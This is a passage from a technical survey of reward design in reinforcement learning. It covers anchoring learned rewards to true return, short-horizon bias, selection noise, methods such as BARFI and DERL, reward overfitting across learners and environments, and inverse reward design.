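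The inequality applies only to one learner, one environment, one budget and one score. For any other budget T′, S_T′(F*) can be as low as the task allows, because the outer loop has no data from after T. In Sorg's fishing example, the best reward for 25,000 steps would make the agent avoid fish over a longer lifetime.

### The ranking at 50 episodes and at 500

These two learning curves are invented for illustration. With a bonus, an agent in the corridor gets a true return of 0 for the first 10 episodes and 0.7 after that. After episode 60 it discovers a loop, and its true return falls permanently to 0.1. With the true reward alone, the agent gets 0 for the first 100 episodes and 0.81 from then on.

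| Score | Bonus, 50 episodes | True reward, 50 episodes | Bonus, 500 episodes | True reward, 500 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return at the end | 0.7 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.81 |
| Summed return | 28 | 0 | 79 | 324 |
| Episodes to reach 0.5 | 11 | Never | 11 | 101 |
| Best return at any point | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.81 |

With a budget of 50 episodes, the bonus does better than the true reward on every score. With 500, the true reward does better on both return at the end and summed return. The change comes at episode 101 for return at the end, but only at episode 155 for summed return, because the bonus's early gains still count. On time to threshold, the bonus does better however long the budget. A simple fix is to count a crossing only if the return stays above the threshold until the budget runs out.

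According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, an October 2026 benchmark of methods that mostly have language models write rewards, Eureka and two of its successors use the measure in the last row, the highest score reached during training. A reward can therefore score well even if the agent's performance collapses after a good peak. The collapse does no harm if the designer saves the agent at its peak and uses that copy, but it comes back if the designer keeps the reward and trains new agents on it for longer.

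### Exact and truncated inner loops

If the outer loop trained every agent to the optimum of its shaped reward, anchoring would reject every reward whose optimum loses true return, but the search could no longer select for learning speed. F = 0 would already achieve the highest possible score, and so would every policy-preserving reward. The ideal potential V* would therefore tie with the potential that traps the greedy learner at A. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* that ignoring the extra reward is one of the optimal solutions to their version of the problem.

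The central dilemma of anchoring is that an exact inner loop protects the intended optimal policy but doesn't measure learning speed, and stopping the loop early to measure speed removes that protection.

Summed return over a very long budget offers a partial way out. Suppose the agent's return eventually settles at J_∞, and let D be what it loses on the way compared with earning J_∞ from the start. Its summed return is then

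T · J_∞ − D.

For large enough T, the first term dominates, so a reward whose final behaviour has a higher return gets a higher score. Among rewards with the same final return, D determines the ranking, and those that reach that return fastest score highest.

The drawback is that T may need to be long. In the example above, 155 episodes are enough because the bonus leads to such a poor final return. If the bonus's agent settled at 0.80 instead of 0.1, the true reward would need more than 6,800 episodes to overtake it. Choosing the bonus may be acceptable in that case, since it lowers the return by only 0.01. A larger problem is that a designer rarely knows whether a curve has settled. A budget of 60 episodes would show the bonus at a steady 0.7. Since each candidate needs its own inner loop, a budget long enough to remove the doubt may require more training than the faster learning saves.

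### The reward that cancels the task

Another problem with an exact inner loop is that a shaped reward's score can depend on how the formulation breaks ties between optimal policies. If F = −R, for example, the shaped reward R + F is zero everywhere, so every policy is optimal for it, including those that are optimal for R.

Many two-level optimization problems break ties in the designer's favour:

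maximize over F the highest J(π) among policies π that are optimal for R + F.

F = −R gets a perfect score under this definition (0.81 in the corridor), although it gives the agent no information. Replacing "highest" with "lowest" would assume the worst case, and F = −R would then score 0 because one of the tied policies never reaches the goal.

Zeng and colleagues use a third rule, which selects the tied policy with the most *entropy*, meaning the one that acts most randomly. They prove that this policy is unique, and that the optimal policies for a reward with a small bonus for randomness converge to it as the bonus shrinks to zero. The proof assumes that every policy keeps visiting every state, which isn't true of the corridor, but the rule can still be applied there. With F = −R, it selects a policy that moves forward or back with equal probability, whose true return is 0.43. This score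 is much fairer, because a real learner that starts from zeros and never sees a reward behaves the same way.

Actually training the agent also settles the question, because the outer loop then measures the poor return of random movement. In this respect, the truncated inner loop is safer than the mathematically cleaner one.

### Short-horizon bias

Truncation leaves later training unchecked, and it can also push the search towards choices that are bad in the long run. In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) call this effect *short-horizon bias* and study it for learning rates, which set the size of a network's update steps.

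Their simplest model is a bowl-shaped loss that is steep in some directions and nearly flat in others, with noise in every update. Large steps make the position jitter along the steep directions, which keeps the loss high. Small steps stop the jitter and lower the loss immediately, but they almost halt progress along the flat directions. An outer loop that optimizes only a few steps ahead therefore shrinks the steps too early. In a 1,000-dimensional version run for 250 steps, choosing each step size greedily gave a final loss of 63.86, a well-chosen constant setting gave 42.19, and a schedule optimized for the whole run gave 4.25. The bias disappears if there is no noise or if all directions are equally steep.

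Wu and colleagues also trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits, using learning-rate schedules tuned for horizons from 100 to 20,000 steps. The short-horizon schedules did better at first and then fell behind. At 20,000 steps, the schedule tuned for 100 steps had a training loss more than a thousand times that of the schedule tuned for the full run. The schedules differed less in classification error.

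They gave the outer loop far more computation than would be practical, so that any failure would come from its objective and not from a poor search. A weak search may happen to find settings that work over longer runs, so improving the search can make the final result worse.

These experiments are on learning rates, so applying their results to rewards is an inference. It seems reasonable, because exploration involves the same trade-off, lowering return now and raising it later. A short budget will favour rewards that lead to quick, modest gains, as the worm-eating rewards did for Sorg's agent. The method of Zheng, Oh and Singh is the extreme case, since it looks ahead by only one policy update.

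Researchers have since found several ways to look further ahead:

- Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2021), in *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies*, split a long inner run into segments and update the outer parameters after each one. Correction terms accumulate across the segments, so the estimated gradient accounts for delayed effects and has no truncation bias.
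- *Bootstrapped Meta-Learning* (2021) constructs a target from the learner's state after K updates, typically by continuing training a little further. The outer loop then adjusts the learner so that it gets closer to that target within K updates.
- Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, save the inner run at its lowest loss and often restart from there. This moves computation away from the start of training, which the optimizer has already mastered, to the later stages where it tends to fail.

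Huang and colleagues write that training for learned optimizers is still biased towards short runs, eight years after the bias was named. Restarting from saved states alone made training unstable, so they also had the optimizer imitate a standard one at first. With both changes, the accuracy of an image classifier trained by a simple learned optimizer rose from 32% to 75%. Their best optimizer beat two strong hand-designed ones, AdamW and Muon, at training language models with 30 and 124 million parameters, but Muon was still better at 1.3 billion.

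The outer loop of a reward search could restart training from an agent that already does the task well, continue training it on R + F, and check whether its true return falls. In the corridor, the Q-learner that found the goal by luck despite the 0.3 bonus is such an agent, and a little random exploration soon leads it into the loop. A short test starting from this agent would therefore expose a loop that a short test from scratch might miss.

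### The best of many noisy scores

The anchoring inequality also assumes that the search uses each candidate's exact average score. In practice, the search estimates that average from a few training runs, whose scores vary by chance. The candidate with the highest measured score therefore tends to be one whose runs scored above its true average.

Suppose 100 candidates are equally good, and each measured score has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of the 100 scores is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner looks about 2.5 × 0.05 = 0.125 better than it is. This overestimate grows with the number of candidates, reaching about 0.16 for 1,000. Averaging four runs per candidate halves the noise, which reduces the overestimate for 100 candidates to about 0.06.

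Noise can also make the search choose a worse reward than F = 0. If the true reward is really 0.05 better than the other 99 candidates, which are all equally good, the search picks it only about 8% of the time.

Retraining the winning reward with new random seeds gives an unbiased estimate of its score, but the designer may still have chosen a bad reward. To guard against this, the designer should also retrain with F = 0 and keep the learned reward only if it wins again. This second comparison has two candidates instead of 100, so it comes much closer to the guarantee in the inequality.

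### Behaviour alignment rewards

Gupta, Chandak and colleagues start from a reward that a designer has added as a hint, and which may be a bad one. Their method, BARFI, learns how far to trust it. The agent trains on

φ₁(s, a) + φ₂(s) · (true reward) + φ₃(s) · (hint),

where the outer loop adjusts φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃ to raise the true return. If the hint misleads the agent in some state, the outer loop can set φ₃ to zero there, or make it negative.

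BARFI differentiates through the end point of training instead of through each step on the way. Once the policy has converged, its update is zero. If a small change in φ moves the update away from zero, the policy parameters θ must shift to bring it back, which gives

dθ/dφ = −(∂Δ/∂θ)⁻¹ · ∂Δ/∂φ,

where Δ is the policy's update. The outer loop can then work out how φ affects the true return of the converged policy without storing the whole training run.

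Because an exact inner loop doesn't reward speed, BARFI also learns the discount factor the agent trains with and subtracts a penalty proportional to it, on the idea that a reward is easier to learn from if a short-sighted agent can use it. But in the corridor, this penalty hardly distinguishes a helpful reward from F = 0. Moving forward is optimal for the true reward at every discount factor above zero, so the penalty can shrink almost to nothing while the agent still has to find the goal by chance. The penalty measures how far ahead an agent must look, which is related to learning time but not identical to it. Sowerby and colleagues deal with this by also requiring a minimum action gap.

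The results support the claim that BARFI can resist bad hints:

| Method | CartPole, good hint | CartPole, bad hint | MountainCar, good hint | MountainCar, partly useful hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARFI | 487.2 | 475.5 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Hint added directly | 498.9 | 9.0 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Hint used as a potential | 9.0 | 500 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In a grid world that gave 100 for reaching the goal and 50 for each visit to the central cell, BARFI learned to penalize the centre. The central-cell reward is the corridor's bonus on a larger scale, and anchoring removed it. Quadrupling the effort penalty on a simulated running robot stopped the ordinary learners from making progress, but BARFI still made progress.

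The last row of the table is an unfair test of potential-based shaping because its hints depend on the agent's action, and the invariance theorem covers only potentials over states. With a discount factor below 1, a fixed-size hint for good actions becomes a small penalty for repeating them, which explains why good hints failed and a bad one succeeded.

The table also leaves out agents trained on the true reward alone, which the anchoring inequality uses for comparison. BARFI starts each inner loop from the policy the previous one produced, so its scores show that the joint process ends with a good policy, but not how fast a new agent would learn from the final reward.

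### Inner problems with a bonus for randomness

BARFI assumes that the inner loop converges to a single policy. Recent theoretical work tries to guarantee this by adding a bonus for randomness to the inner problem. The bonus makes the optimal policy unique and the optimization problem smoother. But like any added reward, a bonus of fixed size can change which policy is best. Most of the two-level reinforcement learning algorithms that Zeng and colleagues list keep the bonus fixed, so they solve a slightly different problem from the designer's.

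Zeng and colleagues shrink the bonus during training, making it a vanishing reward. Their algorithm updates the reward, the policy and the value estimates in a single loop, and they prove that it converges to a stationary point of the original problem. This takes on the order of ε⁻¹⁰ samples, compared with ε⁻³ with a fixed bonus, where ε is the allowed error, measured as a squared gradient. Halving the error therefore requires up to 1,024 times as many samples with the shrinking bonus, and 8 times as many with the fixed one. In their experiments, keeping the bonus fixed generally led to worse solutions of the original problem.

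This is useful progress toward exact anchoring, but it offers less to someone who wants faster learning. At a stationary point, small changes to the reward no longer help, but the result can still be worse than with F = 0. The proof also requires every state to have some chance of being the starting state in training. In the corridor, some episodes would then begin right next to the goal, which removes most of the difficulty that an added reward is meant to solve. Neither of the paper's two applications, placing a goal in a grid and making a small language model write happy tweets, is about learning speed.

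### Language models that propose rewards

The strongest results for anchoring come from truncated inner loops. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design*, train a small language model to propose rewards for a larger one. Their method, DERL, works like this:

1. The proposer, with 0.5 billion parameters, writes several formulas that combine ready-made signals. For a household task these are whether the agent succeeded and how good its steps were in the first, middle and last third of the attempt.
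2. A separate agent trains on each formula for a fixed budget.
3. Each agent's success rate on validation tasks becomes the proposer's own reward.
4. The proposer updates its parameters to favour formulas that did better than the others in the batch, and the cycle repeats.

The formula that uses only success is among the candidates, so the condition F = 0 is met. One version of DERL finds a single reward for the whole of training, while the other finds a new one for each stage. On two text-based environments, success rates in percent were:

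| Reward | ALFWorld, familiar task types | ALFWorld, new task types | ScienceWorld, familiar task types | ScienceWorld, new task types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 76.6 | 29.7 | 21.1 | 10.9 |
| Average of all signals | 88.1 | 30.5 | 37.9 | 18.0 |
| DERL, single reward | 91.0 | 65.0 | 47.7 | 30.1 |
| DERL, reward per stage | 91.8 | 76.4 | 98.2 | 31.3 |

In mathematics, the extra signals check features such as formatting. Averaging them with correctness lowered accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 59.1% to 54.9%, while DERL's rewards raised it to between 60.5% and 60.9%. The outer loop apparently learned to give less weight to harmful signals, which is what anchoring to true return should achieve.

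Cheng and colleagues also handle selection noise well. They train a fresh agent on the chosen reward and test it on tasks that the search never used, instead of reporting the validation scores that guided the search. On ALFWorld, the single reward came from inner runs of 40 passes over the training data, and the fresh agent then trained for 100. The reward therefore still worked when training ran two and a half times as long as in the search, which is encouraging but far from a guarantee. The final agents trained for no longer than the baselines, but that comparison doesn't count the computation used by the search.

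None of this means that the chosen formulas preserve the optimal policy. The paper illustrates the format with

g₁ + g₂ · g₃/2 − g₄/3,

where g₁ is 1 for success and the others are the step scores for the three parts of the attempt. If step scores lie between 0 and 1, a failed attempt gets at most 0.5 and a successful one at least 0.67, so success always beats failure. But an agent that succeeds 60% of the time with perfect early and middle steps and a last-part score of zero averages 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time with step scores of zero averages 0.9. The formula ranks the less successful agent higher. The outer loop would notice only if training under this formula actually led to such an agent within the budget.

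Anchoring can also happen during a single agent's training. In *InterReal* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a humanoid robot learns to pick up and push boxes while an outer policy keeps adjusting the weights of many reward terms to reduce the robot's error in following a recorded motion. This produced better policies than fixed weights did.

### When the true reward misses the intention

Anchoring protects the intended behaviour only as well as the reward used for scoring captures it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tests this on robot tasks with a hand-written reward, called the reference reward. In most of the methods compared, a language model proposes eight rewards per round for five rounds, an agent trains on each, and the best is chosen using the reference reward or a success measure. Some methods have no access to the reference reward and rely on a model that judges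 video of the robot.

Two people watched clips of the trained robots and rated whether each robot did the task and whether it moved naturally. The clips included 67 learned policies for walking and crawling with a simulated humanoid. Nine of these passed 75% of the reference reward's success level, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Many of the robots flailed. To test whether the learning algorithm was at fault, the researchers programmed two movements by hand, hopping while facing backwards and rocking in place. Both earned a comparable reference reward, so the reference reward fails to distinguish walking from hopping backwards.

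A more worrying case came from a simulated assistive robot that scratches a patient's itch. It scored well on the reference reward even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. This behaviour did score poorly on a separate reward in the same environment, meant to capture the patient's preferences, but that reward wasn't part of the reference score.

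The study is small, with two raters and 257 clips, only 17 of which both raters scored for naturalness. Both raters co-wrote the paper and knew the study's purpose, but they didn't know which method had produced each clip. They agreed less about naturalness than about completion, with rank correlations of 0.54 and 0.83. Across all the tasks, only 11 of the 75 clips rated high for completion were rated low for naturalness. Some of the nine humanoid policies may also have come from methods that never used the reference reward. The hand-programmed movements and the measured force are stronger evidence, since neither depends on the raters' judgment.

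The same paper measured whether the search brings learned rewards closer to the reference reward. It used EPIC, a distance that ignores potential-based shaping and overall scale, so zero means the two rewards have the same optimal policies. On ten robot-arm tasks, the learned rewards started at a distance of 0.2 to 0.3 from the reference, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. The search made the robots better at the tasks, but further rounds did not bring the rewards closer to the reference. Across 40 combinations of method and task, the distance fell significantly in one and rose in ten. It also had almost no correlation with how well the trained robots scored.

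Replacing the reference reward with a model's judgement doesn't yet solve the problem. For poor policies, the study's video judge, Claude Opus 5, was about as close to the benchmark scores as the human raters were. For the best policies, its average error was about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for the humans. An outer loop that relied on this judge would get its least reliable scores when choosing between the strongest candidates.

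## Overfitting to one learner, environment or budget

Scoring a reward term by true return tests it only under the conditions of the search. *Reward overfitting* means a learned reward works with the learner, environment or budget it was tuned on and fails with others. Earlier examples cover all three. The foraging bird's recency bonus helps a bird that can't see where the worm is, but can mislead a bird that sees it. The corridor's 0.1 bonus is harmless unless the door to the goal sticks. Sorg's best reward for a 25,000-step life teaches the agent to avoid fish, which is a bad policy in a longer life.

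Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, give a formal definition. They call the combination of algorithm, settings and environment a *learning context*. (The budget can count as one of the settings.) A reward F overfits a context D₁ if some other reward F′ does worse in D₁ but better over a wider range of contexts D:

S_D₁(F) > S_D₁(F′) and S_D(F) < S_D(F′),

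where S is the average score by true return. Whether F overfits therefore depends on D. If the designer will only ever use one learner in one environment for one budget, D is the same as D₁ and F cannot overfit. The definition also counts tiny losses, so a more practical question is whether F makes a new learner do worse than the true reward alone would.

A misspecified true reward, like the one that scored hopping backwards as highly as walking, looks similar to overfitting. Google DeepMind (2020) attributes such behaviour to the task specification, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. The agent's true return is high, so a better learner may only exploit the loophole more thoroughly. But when a reward overfits, true return is low in the new context, and a designer who measures it there will see the failure.

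Overfitting of a reward differs from ordinary overfitting of a policy, in which an agent memorizes its training mazes and gets lost in a new one. Training a fresh agent in the new maze on the same reward fixes an overfitted policy, but if the reward itself has overfitted, the fresh agent fails too.

### Thirty experts and a hungry agent

Booth and colleagues studied a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry whenever it did not eat on the previous step, and it can eat only when it is not thirsty. On each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. The true reward is 1 for every step on which the agent is not hungry, and each episode lasts 200 steps. Every candidate reward assigns one number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

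They first trained Q-learners on 5,196 such rewards, ranked the rewards by the true return that the agents earned during training, and repeated this with other settings. They then compared four algorithms on 107 rewards that experts had written: Q-learning, its neural-network relative DDQN, and the policy-gradient methods PPO and A2C. Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite to 1 for identical:

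| Change in the learner | Rewards ranked | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 or 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 or 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO or A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO or Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| The other four pairs of algorithms | 107 | −0.08 to −0.01 |

Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.07 means that two learners agree on which of two rewards is better only about 54% of the time. A reward that is fast with one learner may be slow with another, so findings about rewards designed for fast learning, such as those of Sowerby and colleagues, may not hold for other learners.

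Noise probably accounts for some of the disagreement, since each average came from ten agents. Two batches of ten with identical settings would also rank thousands of rewards differently. Some individual differences are clearly real, though. Over 1,000 repeated runs, one reward averaged about 94,000 steps without hunger at a discount factor of 0.8 and about 13,000 at 0.99. Another reward initially averaged 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. In 30 further runs, the averages were roughly 139,000 and 15,000. The gap was expected to shrink because the reward had been chosen for its large gap.

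Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people an hour each to train the best agent they could. The participants chose the reward, the algorithm and its settings. All had studied or used reinforcement learning, and most were PhD students. Any of the available algorithms could learn from the true reward alone, yet 97% of the participants shaped it.

To check whether each submitted reward expressed the task, the researchers ran value iteration, which computes an approximately optimal policy from a full model of the environment, for every placement of food and water. When food and water were close together, 83% of the experts' rewards led to optimal behaviour. Only 47% did when they were as far apart as possible, so the other 53% failed to encode the task.

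Under one participant's reward, the best policy depends on how far the food is from the water. The reward was 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty, 1 for being neither, and −0.05 for being both. An agent that stands at the water and keeps drinking earns close to 0.5 per step. If the food is three steps away, walking there, eating until thirst returns and going back for water averages about 0.6. If it is nine steps away, the agent gets thirsty before arriving about 60% of the time, and the average falls to about 0.4. Drinking forever is then the better policy, but a designer who tested only the layout with nearby food would not see this.

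The study traces many of these errors to how people think about rewards. Most participants (83%) ranked the four situations by how good they seemed and assigned numbers accordingly, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time.

Of the 22 experts whose data allowed the test, 15 (68%) overfitted their rewards to their choice of algorithm or settings. The criterion for overfitting was rather loose. The test retrained DDQN, PPO and A2C with standard settings on every reward a participant had tried, and counted a case if any discarded reward beat the submitted one by 20,000 with any of the three. Over 5,000 episodes, that margin is four steps per episode out of 200. The test also left out the participant's own algorithm, so it did not check that the submitted reward was better there, as the definition requires. Still, in one of the extreme cases, a participant discarded a reward that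 earned 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that earned 1,031.

A follow-up suggests that designers can avoid fitting a reward to one learner by tuning it without training any. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. The practitioners saw pairs of video clips, an expert's preference in each pair, and the return that their current weights gave each clip. Six also saw a score for how well their weights agreed with the expert overall. Agents trained on the final weights landed on the pad 63% of the time in the group that saw the score and 20% in the group that didn't.

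The result is fragile because the groups are so small. The reported spread in the second group implies that one person's reward almost always worked and the other four people's rewards almost never did. Weights tuned this way can still overfit the few clips that the practitioners watched.

### Rewards trained over whole lifetimes

Another approach is to vary the learner and the task during the search, so that a reward has to work for many of them. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, extended the earlier method of differentiating through a policy update from a single agent to many whole training runs, which they call lifetimes:

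1. Draw a task at random and start a new policy with random parameters.
2. Let the policy act and update it by policy gradient, using only the learned reward.
3. After five updates, calculate how the reward's parameters affected the policy, and change them to raise the true return over the rest of the lifetime. A second network estimates the part of that return that lies beyond the five updates.
4. At the end of the lifetime, discard the policy, keep the reward, and start again.

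The reward comes from a recurrent network, which can retain information about all the agent's observations, actions and rewards since its lifetime began. The network can therefore reward exploration early on and stop rewarding it once the agent has found what it needs. Zheng and colleagues ran 64 lifetimes in parallel and updated the reward 200,000 times.

In one test, each lifetime lasts 50 episodes and the agent chooses among three objects. Object A is worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5, and these values stay fixed for the lifetime. Under the learned reward, the agent tries A once and C once, then chooses whichever was better, and never chooses B. In a harder version, A and C swap values every 250 episodes. A few episodes before each swap, the learned reward starts to penalize the object the agent currently prefers, which makes the policy more random and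 quicker to adapt.

The reward that Zheng and colleagues trained with actor-critic agents, a kind of policy-gradient learner, also transferred well to Q-learners. It still worked when they swapped the left and right actions and the up and down actions, and when they added four diagonal moves. They say it transferred because it depends on what happens to the agent and not on which action the agent took.

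They compared the learned reward with two methods that transfer a policy instead. One of them, RL², did better than the learned reward when nothing changed, because its agents already knew how to move around. Both did badly once the actions were reversed, and neither could be used with extra actions or a different learning algorithm.

This does not contradict the near-zero correlations in Hungry Thirsty. A reward can help a new learner without being the best reward for it. The reward network was also far more flexible than four fixed numbers because it could respond to each agent's progress.

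The transfer tests changed the agent but kept the same room and range of tasks. Regularities captured by the reward could hurt agents in other settings. If B suddenly became the most valuable object, the reward would probably keep steering agents away from it, so they would have little chance to discover the change. If the values stopped swapping, penalizing the favourite object every 250 episodes would only reduce true return.

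### A searched reward in new environments

*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) reviews several studies in which learned curiosity programs or update rules worked in environments very different from those used in the search. One rule found on toy problems, for example, worked on Atari games. Those systems learn parts of the learner other than its rewards, which are the subject of Metoyer's own experiment.

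The candidate rewards paid for four events: seeing a new view, picking up an object, dropping one, and opening or closing something. Each event satisfied a "need", which could grow back over time. An evolutionary optimizer called CMA-ES and a random search each tried 120 candidates on two grid-world tasks involving keys and doors. Metoyer then retrained agents on the winners, with 20 new runs per task, and added a third task that the searches had not used. The scores are areas under the success curve, where 1 would mean success from the start:

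| Reward | DoorKey 8×8 | UnlockPickup | KeyCorridor (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward only | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| With a novelty bonus | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Random-search winner | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| CMA-ES winner | 0.84 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Hand-designed | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.77 |

Both winners helped on the new task, so they had not simply fitted the two training tasks. But only 4 of the 20 agents with the CMA-ES winner reached reliable success there, while all 20 with the hand-designed reward did. The hand-designed reward had an advantage on this task. Like the searched reward, it encouraged exploring, but its bonuses for picking up and opening things applied only to the key and the locked door. Metoyer's untested explanation is that agents used up the searched reward's door bonus, which applies only to the first door opened in each episode, on the wrong door. DoorKey has just one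 door, so that task would not have penalized this.

A much smaller change to the environment hurt performance far more. Metoyer added an action that instantly satisfied all the needs and retrained agents on DoorKey. The score fell from 0.83 to 0.14, below that of agents with no added reward.

The new action probably did not change which behaviour was optimal. The added reward can total at most 0.64 in an episode, and an agent can collect all of it with one press and then solve the task. But after the press, picking up the key and opening the door earn no more of this reward, so it stops guiding the agent. Metoyer concludes that a search protects only against failures that its environments contain, and recommends adding foreseeable exploits to them.

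Changing the physics can be less harmful. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, a 2025 paper on inferring rewards from expert behaviour, reports that a reward learned in the lunar lander without wind still produced a policy that landed well when random wind was added. The test covered one environment and one kind of change, and neither it nor Metoyer's test tried a different learning algorithm.

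Rewards written by language models may be especially prone to overfitting because their quality depends so much on selecting among candidates. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) finds that the average candidate fails and that finding a good one takes several runs. The more candidates a search discards, the more the selected reward's performance may depend on the particular learner and environment used to test them.

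### Bonuses tuned on one Atari game

The best-known case of fitting to an environment involves hand-designed bonuses with tuned settings. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) introduced a novelty bonus for large environments and tested it on five Atari games that are hard to explore. The bonus helped most on Montezuma's Revenge and Venture, and Montezuma's Revenge then became the standard game for tuning new bonuses.

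In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) checked how far the gains extended. They tested every bonus with the same learner, Rainbow, a strong relative of Q-learning, and the same budget of 200 million frames. They tuned each bonus on Montezuma's Revenge and reused those settings on other games.

On Montezuma's Revenge, the bonuses helped a great deal, and the 2016 bonus did as well as newer ones. On the other hard games, the bonuses showed no visible difference from ε-greedy exploration, except on Gravitar, where ε-greedy did clearly better. On the easier games, the 2016 bonus did worse than ε-greedy on all but one, while two newer bonuses matched ε-greedy. This fits the later finding of Chen and colleagues that, across 61 games, a constant bonus had no better than an even chance of outperforming the true reward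 alone.

Part of this is overfitting to the environment, since the settings came from a single game. The learner also matters, because researchers had classed these games as hard after an older, weaker learner failed on them with ε-greedy exploration. Taïga and colleagues point out that this classification changes with a stronger learner. In the full version of the study, *On Bonus Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (2020), they suggest that recent gains on Montezuma's Revenge may be due more to changes in network architecture than to better exploration.

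The comparison's implementation of random network distillation left out some techniques that had been critical to the method's original results. Other researchers were also training for ten times as long by then, and the ranking could differ at that budget.

### Reading a reward in the setting it came from

When a reward meets a new environment, an agent could treat it as evidence about what the designer wanted instead of following it literally. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, formalize this idea. They assume that a designer tends to choose rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment:

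P(R̃ given R*) ∝ exp( β · J*(π̃) )

The reward a designer writes may differ from the one they intended. Bayes' rule gives a probability for each reward they might have intended, based on the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment, the return of that behaviour under the intended reward, and how good the designer is at writing rewards. Rewards that produce the same behaviour in training are about equally likely, whichever one the designer wrote.

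The corridor with the sticking door shows how this helps. Suppose an agent receives only the combined reward, 1 for the goal and 0.1 for entering B, and knows that the designer tested this reward with a normal door. Any bonus from 0 to just under 0.19 would have produced the same behaviour in that test, so the choice of 0.1 gives almost no evidence about whether entering B is good in itself. With the sticking door, looping between C and B is best if the bonus is above about 0.066, and pushing at the door is best if it is below. An agent at C that plans for the worst case would push, because pushing is worth 0.34 for every bonus in that range, while looping is worth nothing if the bonus is really 0.

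Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested such worst-case planning in grid worlds where a robot had to reach a target. The training maps had only grass and dirt, and the test maps also had lava, which the designer had forgotten to penalize. Robots that followed the written reward often drove through the lava, while robots that used inverse reward design mostly avoided it. Inverse reward design worked less well when the reward depended on a classifier that had not been trained on lava and could misclassify it as the target.

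The robot's caution would also make it avoid good things that were missing from the training maps, such as a pot of gold. The method also requires solving a planning problem many times, and it needs a set of candidate rewards that includes one close to the intended reward.

A designer who still has the true reward R doesn't need inverse reward design and can search for a new F or train without one. The method is useful when someone passes on R + F as a single function and the recipient can't separate the task from the training aid.

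### Rewards fitted to the learner on purpose

Some methods deliberately make the reward depend on the learner. Devidze's doctoral thesis, *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), develops three versions of reward design. In the simplest, an expert who knows the optimal policy designs one reward before training. In the second, the expert watches the learner during training and keeps redesigning the reward to suit its current policy, so learners that start from different policies get different rewards. In the third, the agent designs its own rewards as it learns.

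In a sequence of rewards like this, the intended policy need not be optimal under any single reward. Suppose a teacher in the corridor gives a reward of 0.3 for entering B until the agent reliably leaves A, then 0.3 for entering C until it reliably leaves B for C, and then no extra reward. Looping is optimal under the first two rewards, but the agent can still learn to walk to the goal as long as the teacher changes each reward before the agent discovers the loop.

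The optimal reward problem gives a reason to tailor a reward to its learner, since a reward that has to suit every learner can't help each one as much as a tailored reward could. From this point of view, a reward is supposed to fit its learner.

One reply is that nobody else should use the reward. A new agent trained on a frozen copy of the teacher's first reward would learn to loop, because the teacher would not be there to change it. Reuse also distorts research. Booth and colleagues give the example of a study in which researchers remove a component from an algorithm and performance falls. If the researchers tuned the reward with that component in place, the fall may only show that the reward no longer suits the algorithm. Booth and colleagues recommend writing two rewards, one that defines the task and one that is treated as a setting of the learner.

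Reusing the procedure that produces the rewards is safer than reusing the rewards themselves. For example, the lifetime-trained network of Zheng and colleagues uses each new agent's history to adjust the rewards it produces. But the procedure can also overfit to the kinds of learner and task it was trained on.

### Tests a designer can run

The most direct test trains several learners on several rewards and compares their true returns. The following numbers are invented. Suppose a search tuned reward F₁ using learner 1, and the highest possible true return is 1:

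| Reward | Learner 1 | Learner 2 | Learner 3 | Learner 1, ten times the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward only | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| F₁, unrestricted | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| F₂, unrestricted | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| F₃, potential-based | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

F₁ overfits learner 1 by the formal definition, because it beats F₂ there but averages 0.50 over the three learners, against 0.70 for F₂. F₁ still has a higher average than the true reward alone, which averages 0.40, but only because the average includes learner 1, the learner used in the search. On learners 2 and 3, F₁ averages 0.30 and the true reward 0.40, so the designer should leave the learner used in the search out of the comparison.

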